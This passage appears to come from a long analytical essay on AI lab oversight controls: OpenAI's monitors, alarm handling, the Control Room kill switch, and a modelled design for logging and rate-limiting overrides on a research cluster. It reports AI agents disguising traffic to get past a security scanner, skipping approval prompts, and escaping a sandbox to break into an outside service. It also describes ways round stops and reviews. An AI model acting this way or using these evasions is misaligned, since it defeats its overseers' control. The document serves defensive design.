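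This comes close to a break-glass override, because the user alone decides to lift the block. The user knows the task and may be the quickest person to recognise a false alarm, but they also want the result. OpenAI does not mention anyone else reviewing these decisions or report how often users let a paused session continue.

The company had built the monitor after the model repeatedly worked around restrictions. In one case, after a security scanner blocked the model, it disguised what it was sending and told the user why. A user who read that message could have objected, so the case supports involving the user. But this check depends on the user reading messages from a session that may run for days.

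OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying earlier misbehaviour. The monitor caught considerably more than the previous safeguards had, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model had started another coding session with a flag that skips the usual approval requests, although the task did not require the flag. Using an override for convenience like this is harmless in a single case but would be a bad habit across thousands of jobs.

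In August, OpenAI introduced a stricter procedure for serious alarms in training and testing. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If each step takes the full 30 minutes, the pause comes an hour after the concern surfaced.

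On 27 June, the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need proof of a false alarm to let it continue. The June alarm was not false, since the tool had detected real activity. If the system rated such an alarm as severe, knowing that the traffic came from a hacking test would no longer be enough reason to let the test continue.

After a few harmless alarms from hacking tests, staff could start calling any alarm with a familiar explanation a "false positive". The research team also helps decide how to handle alarms, and it may have waited weeks for the run.

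The August rule relies on people to act. OpenAI said it was working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it paged did not respond within a short time. This would help when nobody responds, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when people responded and made the wrong decision.

The monitoring requirement covers tests and reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It applies whenever the model has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a newer model it had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities, and extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

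For every 100 chips the monitored models use to produce output, OpenAI would need roughly 20 more to monitor it, though the figure varies widely between jobs. This is expensive, but it allows a first look at every event, which the hospitals could not afford.

The first check of an event has to use few resources. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence that starts with simple detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, automated investigators and finally people. Each stage can clear harmless events before they reach the next, more resource-intensive one. But if the early stages clear a dangerous event by mistake, no person will review it.

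During the September incident, the system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was well within the limits OpenAI had set in August. However, this is evidence from only one incident, and the problem on 27 June was not slow detection.

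OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through the new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident and knew what the system needed to catch. A replay also cannot show whether the staff would have acted on the alert.

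### Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a faster way to act on a decision to intervene. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job using a model and cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of such a decision.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how Control Room manages a job's permission to use a model. When a researcher starts a job, the job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier linked to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. The job attaches this identifier to each request for model output. Before answering, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a person or a monitor has stopped the job, the model produces no more output for it.

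The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the software stores each permission briefly, since checking it every time would create too much traffic. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. However, 35 seconds matters little compared with the 30 minutes that staff have to judge an alarm. An agent can do a lot in that time, so further safety gains would have to come mainly from faster decisions.

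Control Room keeps checking a job's permission throughout the run, unlike an admission check. It relies on the approved safety case and the job's current status and doesn't examine the code, so a researcher could presumably change the code after approval and keep the same safety case.

Stopping a job in Control Room also leaves the researcher's own code running. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because research code is decentralised and changes often. The same conditions make it hard to require a review of every experiment. Putting the check there makes sense for agents like those of July, which can do nothing without model output. It offers little protection against the malicious second line in the earlier 2 a.m. example. Copying a model requires no output from it, so the line would keep running after the stop. Network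 restrictions would have to prevent the copy from leaving.

The system fails closed if Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it. The Insider reports that when the system was announced, this applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system, because a stop has no effect on a model that does not request permission.

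Failing closed creates demand for an override because one fault can halt research across the company. Detailed accounts by The Indian Express (*OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*), ETV Bharat and Raj mention no way to use a model while Control Room is down or to continue a job after a stop. The engineers who maintain the system may still have an override, since they need some way to repair it. Facebook's 2021 outage showed how slow repairs can be when the repair tools depend on what has failed.

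OpenAI may face an unusual version of that problem. It expects AI models to soon do most of its security work. If the models that investigate failures get their permission from Control Room, they will stop working when Control Room fails. The company could avoid this by running them on its separate infrastructure for customers, which already has other ways to shut models down.

A researcher might also get around a stop without an override. The stop applies to a job's identifier, so the researcher could register the same work again under a new identifier. OpenAI can prevent this by suspending the safety case along with the job, but the published accounts of the mechanism do not mention such a step. Without it, the restarted job would look like any other new job in the log.

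### Deadlines and the cost of stopping

The best-documented example of time pressure at OpenAI concerns its products. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over competition with Google, according to press reports summarised in The Hans India's *ChatGPT Restored After Brief Outage as OpenAI Enters ‘Code Red’ Mode*. He ordered several teams to concentrate on ChatGPT, moved staff between teams and required daily check-ins with the leaders in charge. The company postponed work on advertising, shopping and a health agent. The reports do not mention anyone relaxing a security rule, so they are not evidence of overrides.

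OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after finding that intruders had taken control of an internal service. A deadline could explain the quick restart, but the staff may equally have believed that their repairs had solved the problem, particularly as the leaders did not know what the agents had been doing.

Later that summer OpenAI accepted much longer delays. Right after the break-in, it stopped its advanced models from running on research clusters in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give an amount.

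Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time. Its internal policy required a pause once a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, to allow time for further safeguards, and the company had determined that Astra presented such a risk. The pause is therefore evidence that OpenAI kept a commitment even when doing so meant halting some of its own development. The pause was only partial, and Axios observed that month that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether.

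Short and long pauses in training create different pressures. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. A 30-minute pause wastes $10,000, while a two-week pause wastes about $6.7 million if the chips stand idle. Few managers would argue for ignoring a severe alarm to save $10,000. During a long pause, they have far more reason to argue over when to restart, especially if a competitor is still training.

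OpenAI restarted work in stages after the July break-in. It first restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed jobs one by one and kept each paused until it met the new requirements. Safety and alignment research moved to the new environments first. This resembles what Chromium did when it abolished "to be reviewed" commits, because researchers got an approved way to do some of their work before they had to find their own workarounds.

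The August plan also promises clear rules on who may pause a job, isolate a system or approve its return to service. In early July, someone approved the restart without understanding how the agents had behaved, so a rule naming the approver will help only if the responders give that person the full account.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI does not appear to publish an override rate for its research cluster. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end jobs, or how many of the interventions followed false alerts. Outsiders know how fast a stop is meant to be, but OpenAI has not released independent measurements of the system's performance.

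Three rates would be useful: network exceptions per research job, alarms that users dismissed as a share of all sessions the monitor paused, and severe alarms that staff judged false as a share of all severe alarms. Adding the counts together would be meaningless, because a researcher who continues a paused session has done something quite different from a manager who approves internet access.

A fall in the number of stops would be especially hard to interpret, because the models might be behaving better, the monitor might have become less sensitive, or staff might be calling more alarms false. OpenAI adjusted its session monitor after introducing it, to reduce unnecessary interruptions. That was sensible if the interruptions were unnecessary, but anyone comparing the rate of stops before and after would need to know about the adjustment.

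OpenAI let outsiders examine the July incident. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked key findings and advised on improvements. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, assessed the agents' behaviour and were to publish their own report. Their independence is valuable because OpenAI had an interest in how readers understood the incident.

But these reviewers came in after the break-in to investigate one event. An assessment of the agents' behaviour can explain why the agents left the sandbox, but not necessarily why the on-call staff let them continue on 27 June. To understand that decision, a reviewer would need the alert, the responders' notes and their reasons. The Safety Advisory Group, which assesses whether safeguards are adequate, is better placed to follow such decisions over time, but its members are leaders within OpenAI.

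An outside auditor with regular access could draw a random sample of the severe alarms that staff had judged false and check each against what the agents had done. A sample of only the jobs that staff had stopped would miss decisions like the one of 27 June. The auditor would not need access to the models or details of unrepaired flaws.

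## Logging, review and rate limits for an AI research cluster

No AI developer appears to have published enough about its overrides to show which controls keep them rare, so this section uses an invented cluster to show how the controls affect one another. Every figure in the table is an assumption, as is every later number that follows "suppose" or "assume". Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

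| Assumption about the cluster | Value |
|---|---|
| Researchers | 300, in 20 teams |
| Jobs a month under the code-integrity rule | 10,000 |
| Overrides a month | 200, or 2 percent |
| Overrides whose jobs can read model weights | 30 of the 200 |
| Wait for an ordinary code review | 4 hours |
| Time to declare an override | 2 minutes |
| Time to review one override properly | 45 minutes |

The 10,000 jobs do not include small experiments. These run without review in a separate part of the cluster that has no internet connection, customer data or valuable weights, so nobody needs an override to run them.

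### The engineer's choice

An engineer who only wants a job to start has a reason to override when

*W* > *e* + *p* × *c*

Here *W* is the time an engineer loses by waiting for the ordinary review, *e* is the time it takes to override, *p* is the chance that somebody questions the override, and *c* is the time the engineer spends answering. Suppose the engineer loses the whole four hours, an override takes two minutes, reviewers question one override in ten, and answering them takes an hour. The engineer then loses 240 minutes by waiting, or an average of 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 8 minutes by overriding.

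More auditing would not change this choice, because the engineer would lose only 62 minutes even if reviewers questioned every override. Putting reviewers on call could change it by cutting the wait to 30 minutes. If reviewers then questioned half of all overrides, overriding would take the engineer 2 + 0.5 × 60 = 32 minutes on average, slightly longer than waiting.

| Control | Term it changes |
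|---|---|
| Reviewers on call, clearer error messages | Lowers *W* |
| Second approver | Raises *e* |
| Alarms and log review | Raise *p* |
| Talk with a manager, loss of override rights | Raises *c* |

In a real outage, *W* is so large that the engineer will override anyway, as the company would want. The inequality is little help in predicting what a thief will do, because a thief gains a model rather than a few hours, and an outsider using a stolen account never bears *c*.

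Raising *c* has drawbacks, even though it looks like the easiest control. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an organisation that chooses both how often to audit and how hard to punish. In the model, a harsh policy harms the organisation whether or not it catches anyone, for example because fearful staff work less well. A researcher who expects punishment for an honest override may leave a broken service down until morning.

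Harsh penalties also tempt the auditor to slack off. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a standard result from inspection theory called the paradox of penalties, in which a higher penalty lets the inspector inspect less and the equilibrium rate of violations stays the same. In laboratory experiments, people responded to penalties more than the theory predicts, so the paradox does not always hold. A company can largely avoid it by announcing what share of overrides it will read and keeping to it. Blocki and colleagues include this commitment in their model.

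Letting staff override first and answer for it later has some theoretical support. Zhao and Johnson (2010), in *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives*, conclude from a mathematical model that self-granted access, combined with audits and incentives, can prevent staff from having too much or too little access. They did not test this on a workforce. Schneier (2009), in *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?*, describes Johnson's work on such systems, which included both rewards for compliance and penalties, and mentions that Intel issued "speeding tickets" to violators. For overrides made for convenience, a small, predictable penalty like this probably works better than a rare and severe one.

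A warning on the override screen can raise the engineer's own estimate of *p* before any review takes place. In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) studied when a hospital should tell a user that an access may be investigated. They used data on more than 10 million record openings at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which had produced over 26,000 alerts. Choosing warnings and audits together gave the auditor better results than auditing alone. Because the attackers were simulated, the study is weak evidence of how staff would react. Yan and colleagues also count it as a loss when a warning deters someone with a legitimate need, as the thought of the log deterred some staff in Oslo. The cluster's warning should therefore say plainly that an outage is a good reason to continue.

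### What the log has to contain

The cluster's controller should record at least these details of each override:

- the account, and whether a person or an agent used it
- for an agent, the task it had and the person who set that task
- a snapshot of the code, the build command and the job's settings
- the data and weights the job could read, and those it did read
- the requirement that the job failed
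- the reason, as a reference to an incident or ticket
- the time the override started, when it expires and when the job stopped
- the second approver, if there was one

When agents work under engineers' accounts, logging only the engineer's name is not enough to review an override. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for giving agents their own credentials, would link every action to the credential used and the person who authorised it. A reviewer could then see whether an engineer chose to override or only approved an agent's request.

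The snapshot must include the build command because source code does not fully determine what a program does. Spradlin and colleagues point out that one option of a common compiler lets a user replace names in the source during the build and completely change the program's behaviour. A reviewer who read only the source would miss the change.

The storage system should record what the job read, since a malicious job could falsify its own logs. Comparing that record with what the job was allowed to read also helps the reviewer, because a job that had access to the weights but never opened them is much less worrying than one that read every file.

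A typed reason is easy to invent. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues report in *Design for Least Privilege*, a companion chapter to *Deploying Code*, that Google links audit records to bug, ticket or customer case numbers, which programs can check. On the cluster, a program could check whether the incident existed, was open at the time and concerned the same service. It would reject a made-up number without a reviewer's involvement. During a sudden outage there may be no ticket yet, so the engineer should be able to add the number within, say, a day.

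An override should start one particular job, not open a command line on the machine. According to Barrett and colleagues, a record that someone opened a command-line session doesn't show what they did in it, and a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record the commands. If a repair requires a command line, they suggest routing the session through a closely monitored intermediate machine, where a colleague may have to approve each command.

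*Least privilege*, a page by the software-architecture project arc42, gives the example of emergency rights that end within four hours, with a review within two business days. Four hours is enough to repair most services, but that limit would cut off a three-week training run. For training, a better rule would let the job continue past its expiry if a colleague has approved the snapshot by then. In the 2 a.m. example, a colleague reads and approves the one-line fix in the morning, and the run continues as reviewed code. If nobody approves it, the job saves its progress and stops. A daily recheck like Google's would find jobs still running after their permission had ended.

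### Keeping the log out of the user's reach

The person who used an override may have the strongest motive to change its record. Their unreviewed program may also control the machine it runs on. If that machine holds the only log, the program can copy the model weights and then delete the entry.

The controller should therefore write the record before the job starts and send it to a store run by another team. Neither the engineer nor the job should have credentials to change that store. Cluster administrators shouldn't either, because the log records their overrides too.

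*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which a central program makes all changes on behalf of AI agents and signs a record of each decision. It writes one kind of record when it refuses a request and another when it attempts the change, so an investigator can distinguish a blocked attempt from one that went through. The signature exposes any later alteration of a record but not its deletion, so the cluster should also number the entries consecutively. A reviewer who sees entry 4,117 followed by 4,119 then knows that an entry is missing.

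If the store is unreachable during an outage, the controller can keep signed records and forward them later. Until the connection returns, it should refuse jobs that can read weights, because a lost record would matter most for those jobs.

### How many overrides to read

An alarm should go to the security team as soon as an override starts, since copying a file can take only minutes. The team can check in a few minutes whether there is an incident and whether the job has touched the weights. A full review takes longer, because the reviewer has to read the code and compare it with the reason given for the override. At 45 minutes each, reviewing the 200 overrides would take 150 hours, or nearly a month of full-time work for one person. Reviewing ten of them would take 7.5 hours.

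The chance that a random sample catches something depends on how many improper overrides there are. Let *N* be the number of overrides, *m* the number that are improper and *n* the number that the reviewer reads. C(*a*, *b*) stands for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. There are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples, and C(*N* − *m*, *n*) of them contain only proper overrides. The chance of reading at least one improper override is therefore

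1 − C(*N* − *m*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Suppose that 2 of the 200 overrides are improper and the reviewer reads a sample of 20. The probability of missing the first improper override is 180/200. If the reviewer misses it, 179 of the other 199 overrides are also unread, so the probability of missing the second is 179/199. Multiplying the two gives about an 81 percent chance of missing both, and so about a 19 percent chance of reading at least one.

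Reviewers may read an improper override without recognising that it is improper. Suppose they miss 3 in 10 of those they read, and that each miss is independent of the others.

| Overrides read | Hours | Chance of catching at least one of two, without errors | The same, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 10% | 7% |
| 20 | 15 | 19% | 14% |
| 100 | 75 | 75% | 58% |
| 200 | 150 | 100% | 91% |

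Assuming independence overstates the chance of catching at least one override if one skilled person disguised both in the same way, because a reviewer fooled by one would probably be fooled by the other.

As with the hospital logs, random samples are better at measuring habits than at finding a thief. If engineers made 20 of the 200 overrides for convenience, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them 89 percent of the time.

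To catch theft, reviewers have to read every override that could allow it. On this cluster, those are the 30 overrides whose jobs could read weights. Reviewers also read a random tenth of the other 170, and the 47 reviews take about 35 hours a month. If both improper overrides are among the 30, reviewers with the assumed error rate catch at least one of them 91 percent of the time, the same as if they had read all 200.

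An insider who knows this plan would try to keep their overrides out of the fully reviewed group. The controller should therefore sort overrides by what the job could reach and ignore what the engineer wrote about it. The insider could still use a job from the randomly sampled group to plant code that a later job with access to the weights would run, so the sampling rate should never fall to zero.

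The assumed error rate is the least certain number in the calculation, but a company can measure its own. According to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, the economist Rahman showed that an occasional deliberate violation can keep a monitor honest. On the cluster, the security team could plant harmless but improper overrides among those that the reviewers read. If it planted five a month and the reviewers caught 42 of the 60 in a year, the estimated catch rate would be 70 percent, give or take about 12 points. These tests would also expose a reviewer who approves everything without reading it, which a report of completed reviews cannot do.

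Google usually leaves the review of break-glass overrides to the user's own team, according to Barrett and colleagues. A team might go through the past week's overrides at its weekly meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps opening a resource they don't need, or when people use an override so often that they need a better ordinary tool. A central team looks for intruders, who may leave only one or two odd events in each team they pass through. The cluster needs both kinds of review for the 30 overrides that could give access to weights, but the weekly meeting is enough for the sample of the rest.

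### A limit that does not refuse

Review happens after the fact, so 200 overrides a month could become 2,000 before anyone has dealt with the first batch. A rate limit caps the number directly. A common form is the token bucket, in which each override uses one token and the bucket refills at a fixed rate until it is full.

Suppose each team's bucket holds three tokens and gains one every two days. A team that starts with a full bucket can make at most 3 + 15 = 18 overrides in a 30-day month without further conditions. The average team on this cluster makes ten a month, so most teams would rarely notice the limit. But a team that overrides once a day would run out of tokens after five days, and after that it would have no token for every other override.

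When the bucket is empty, an override on the cluster should require a second person's approval. The hard-stop trial, in which a block delayed treatment for patients who needed it, is a good argument against refusing the override outright. With the approval rule, the override remains available, but *e* rises from two minutes to however long it takes to find and persuade a colleague.

Suppose the storage system fails at 2 a.m. and the engineer on call needs five overrides within an hour to restore it. If the bucket is full, the engineer can make the first three alone. The fourth and fifth need a second approver, and if each approval takes five minutes, the limit adds ten minutes to the repair. If the limit instead blocked all overrides once the bucket was empty, the fourth would have to wait almost two days and the fifth almost four.

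If the team has already used its tokens for convenience, all five overrides need approval, which adds 25 minutes. This gives colleagues a reason to object when someone wastes tokens, although they may also start to resent honest use. For a long outage, the second approver could instead approve the whole incident, letting named engineers override the rule for the affected service for one hour. Without the time limit, the approval would become a standing exception.

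The second approver has to be awake and able to refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not dare to reject a request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer approvals they have doubts about to a security team afterwards, and having other people independently audit some or all approvals. On the cluster, the approver should come from a rota of people outside the requesting team.

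Studies of people who supervise AI agents suggest that approvers also tire. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the action had been approved automatically, sometimes because users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 cases the prompt gave users too little information to judge the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

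The token bucket helps reduce approval fatigue because a team needs approval only after it has used up its tokens. The request should also show the approver what has changed since the last reviewed version and which data the job can reach, since a command such as "run setup" reveals almost nothing about either.

The program that counts tokens should be separate from the tools that start jobs. Barrett and colleagues recommend an independent rate limiter for automated changes, so that a fault in the automation is unlikely to also disable the limit.

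### Splitting and hiding overrides

A limit per person would be easy to get around. In a team of 15, an engineer with no tokens left could ask any of 14 colleagues to start the job. A token bucket shared by the whole team prevents this, but the engineer can still ask a friend in another team to start it.

Split overrides are also hard to see when each reviewer reads only part of the log. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) studies this kind of arrangement and gives the example of managers who audit only the people reporting to them. Suppose six engineers under six managers each override the rule twice for the same program. Each manager sees only two of the twelve overrides. The central team should therefore also group the log by code snapshot, service and dataset. A second bucket for each service would apply the limit no matter how many people shared the work.

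Hiding overrides is a bigger problem because it leaves no override records to group. Managers who must keep the override rate below a target can ask for standing exceptions or loosen the policy. Researchers can avoid overrides without a manager's help by getting approval for a program that only loads and runs whatever script it finds in a shared folder. The admission check passes the program every time, even though no one has reviewed the script.

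The company can search for such programs by comparing the files that running jobs load with the reviewed source. Above all, it should not tie bonuses or rankings to the override rate. Honest reports of many overrides are more useful than a low rate achieved by not reporting them, because the company can learn from the reports where the ordinary route is too slow.

### Does this slow research down?

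The controls slow some research. Suppose that because of them, engineers wait for review in 120 of the 200 cases, and each wait lasts 30 minutes instead of the two minutes an override takes. The waits add 56 hours a month, or about 11 minutes per researcher. The 35 hours of reading are additional.

The larger cost is the on-call reviewers. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, although people on call at home can cover the nights more cheaply. Everyone who uses the ordinary review then gets an answer in 30 minutes instead of four hours, including the many researchers who never override anything. The expense is easy to defend for large training runs because idle chips cost so much.

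Researchers who study the newest model itself would still lose out, because their work requires the weights and so cannot move to the unrestricted part of the cluster. If they change their code 20 times a day, even a 30-minute review of each change is far too slow. The company would have to let them work through an interface that returns the results of queries about the model without giving out the weights, which would rule out some experiments.

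### Overrides and AI agents

Agents on this cluster should not hold override credentials. An agent may prepare a request, with the code, the error message and the incident number, but a person has to declare the emergency.

He and Yu propose the same separation. In their design, agents have no lasting rights to change live systems and cannot access emergency credentials. A human operator signs any override, and the system raises an alert and keeps a permanent record. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' access to tools, similarly requires that an agent's own credentials never be enough to approve a high-risk change.

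A prototype by He and Yu blocked every forbidden request in nine kinds of test, with 1,000 cases of each, and typically added 28 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes. They designed the tests themselves, and the protection depends on the cluster rejecting every change that bypasses the prototype. An override triggered by a text label that any program can add to a job would therefore defeat the protection. The override should require something an agent cannot supply, such as a touch on a hardware key.

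Agents can also gain rights by editing the files that define their permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, lets agents edit a user's project files freely but always requires the user's approval before they write elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because an agent could otherwise change its own permission settings. At its middle level of autonomy, the user must also confirm every workflow that the agent submits. On the cluster, agents' edits to shared job templates need to require approval too.

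Most urgent repairs by an agent would restore the last version that worked, which has already passed review. The cluster can allow these rollbacks in advance, much as Chromium's bot approves clean reverts. Speed is the best argument for giving agents the override, and this rule would let them make most urgent repairs without one, even at 3 a.m., before a person could respond. An agent would need an override only to run new code, and a person should review those cases.

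Human sign-off adds little if the person signs whatever an agent prepares. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who work with coding agents, found that only 20 percent logged or audited the agents' actions. It also found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary read its approval requests less closely. It recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether.

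Agents' requests should also have their own bucket. An agent stuck in a loop that asks every ten seconds would use up a team's three tokens in under half a minute, leaving none for the engineer on call if the storage system failed. Each agent might instead be allowed two requests a day, and a third would pause the agent and notify the person who set its task. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a denial, so the security team should also check what an agent tried after a refusal.

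### Should there be an override at all?

Some people would abolish the override on a cluster that holds valuable weights, because a stolen model cannot be recovered and most research can wait. Even supporters of the override-and-audit approach accept part of this argument. *A Longer Leash*, a Tuck School of Business article about Zhao and Johnson's research, reports that they caution firms against using such a scheme for their most sensitive information. Model weights are surely in that category.

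The admission check will eventually fail and need repair. If the company has not built an override for that purpose, an administrator will improvise one, probably by switching off the check for the whole cluster. In that case, forbidding overrides would have let in every job unchecked instead of just one, and left a poorer record.

The objection is much stronger against overrides by one person. For jobs that can read weights, the bucket should hold no tokens, so that every override needs a second approver. On the assumed figures, this means 30 approvals a month, or one a day, which the people on the rota can consider properly. The override should also lift only the rule about code and leave the limits on network traffic in place, so that an unreviewed job can read the weights but cannot send them anywhere.

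Repairing the check itself requires a broader override, because the system that counts tokens and finds approvers may be down as well. Barrett and colleagues would restrict this override to the engineers responsible for keeping services running, and they want the responsible teams to test it regularly. For one kind of network failure, they would allow it only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security. Requiring two engineers to work from a locked room would be too slow for starting training jobs, but reasonable for repairing the system that authorizes them.
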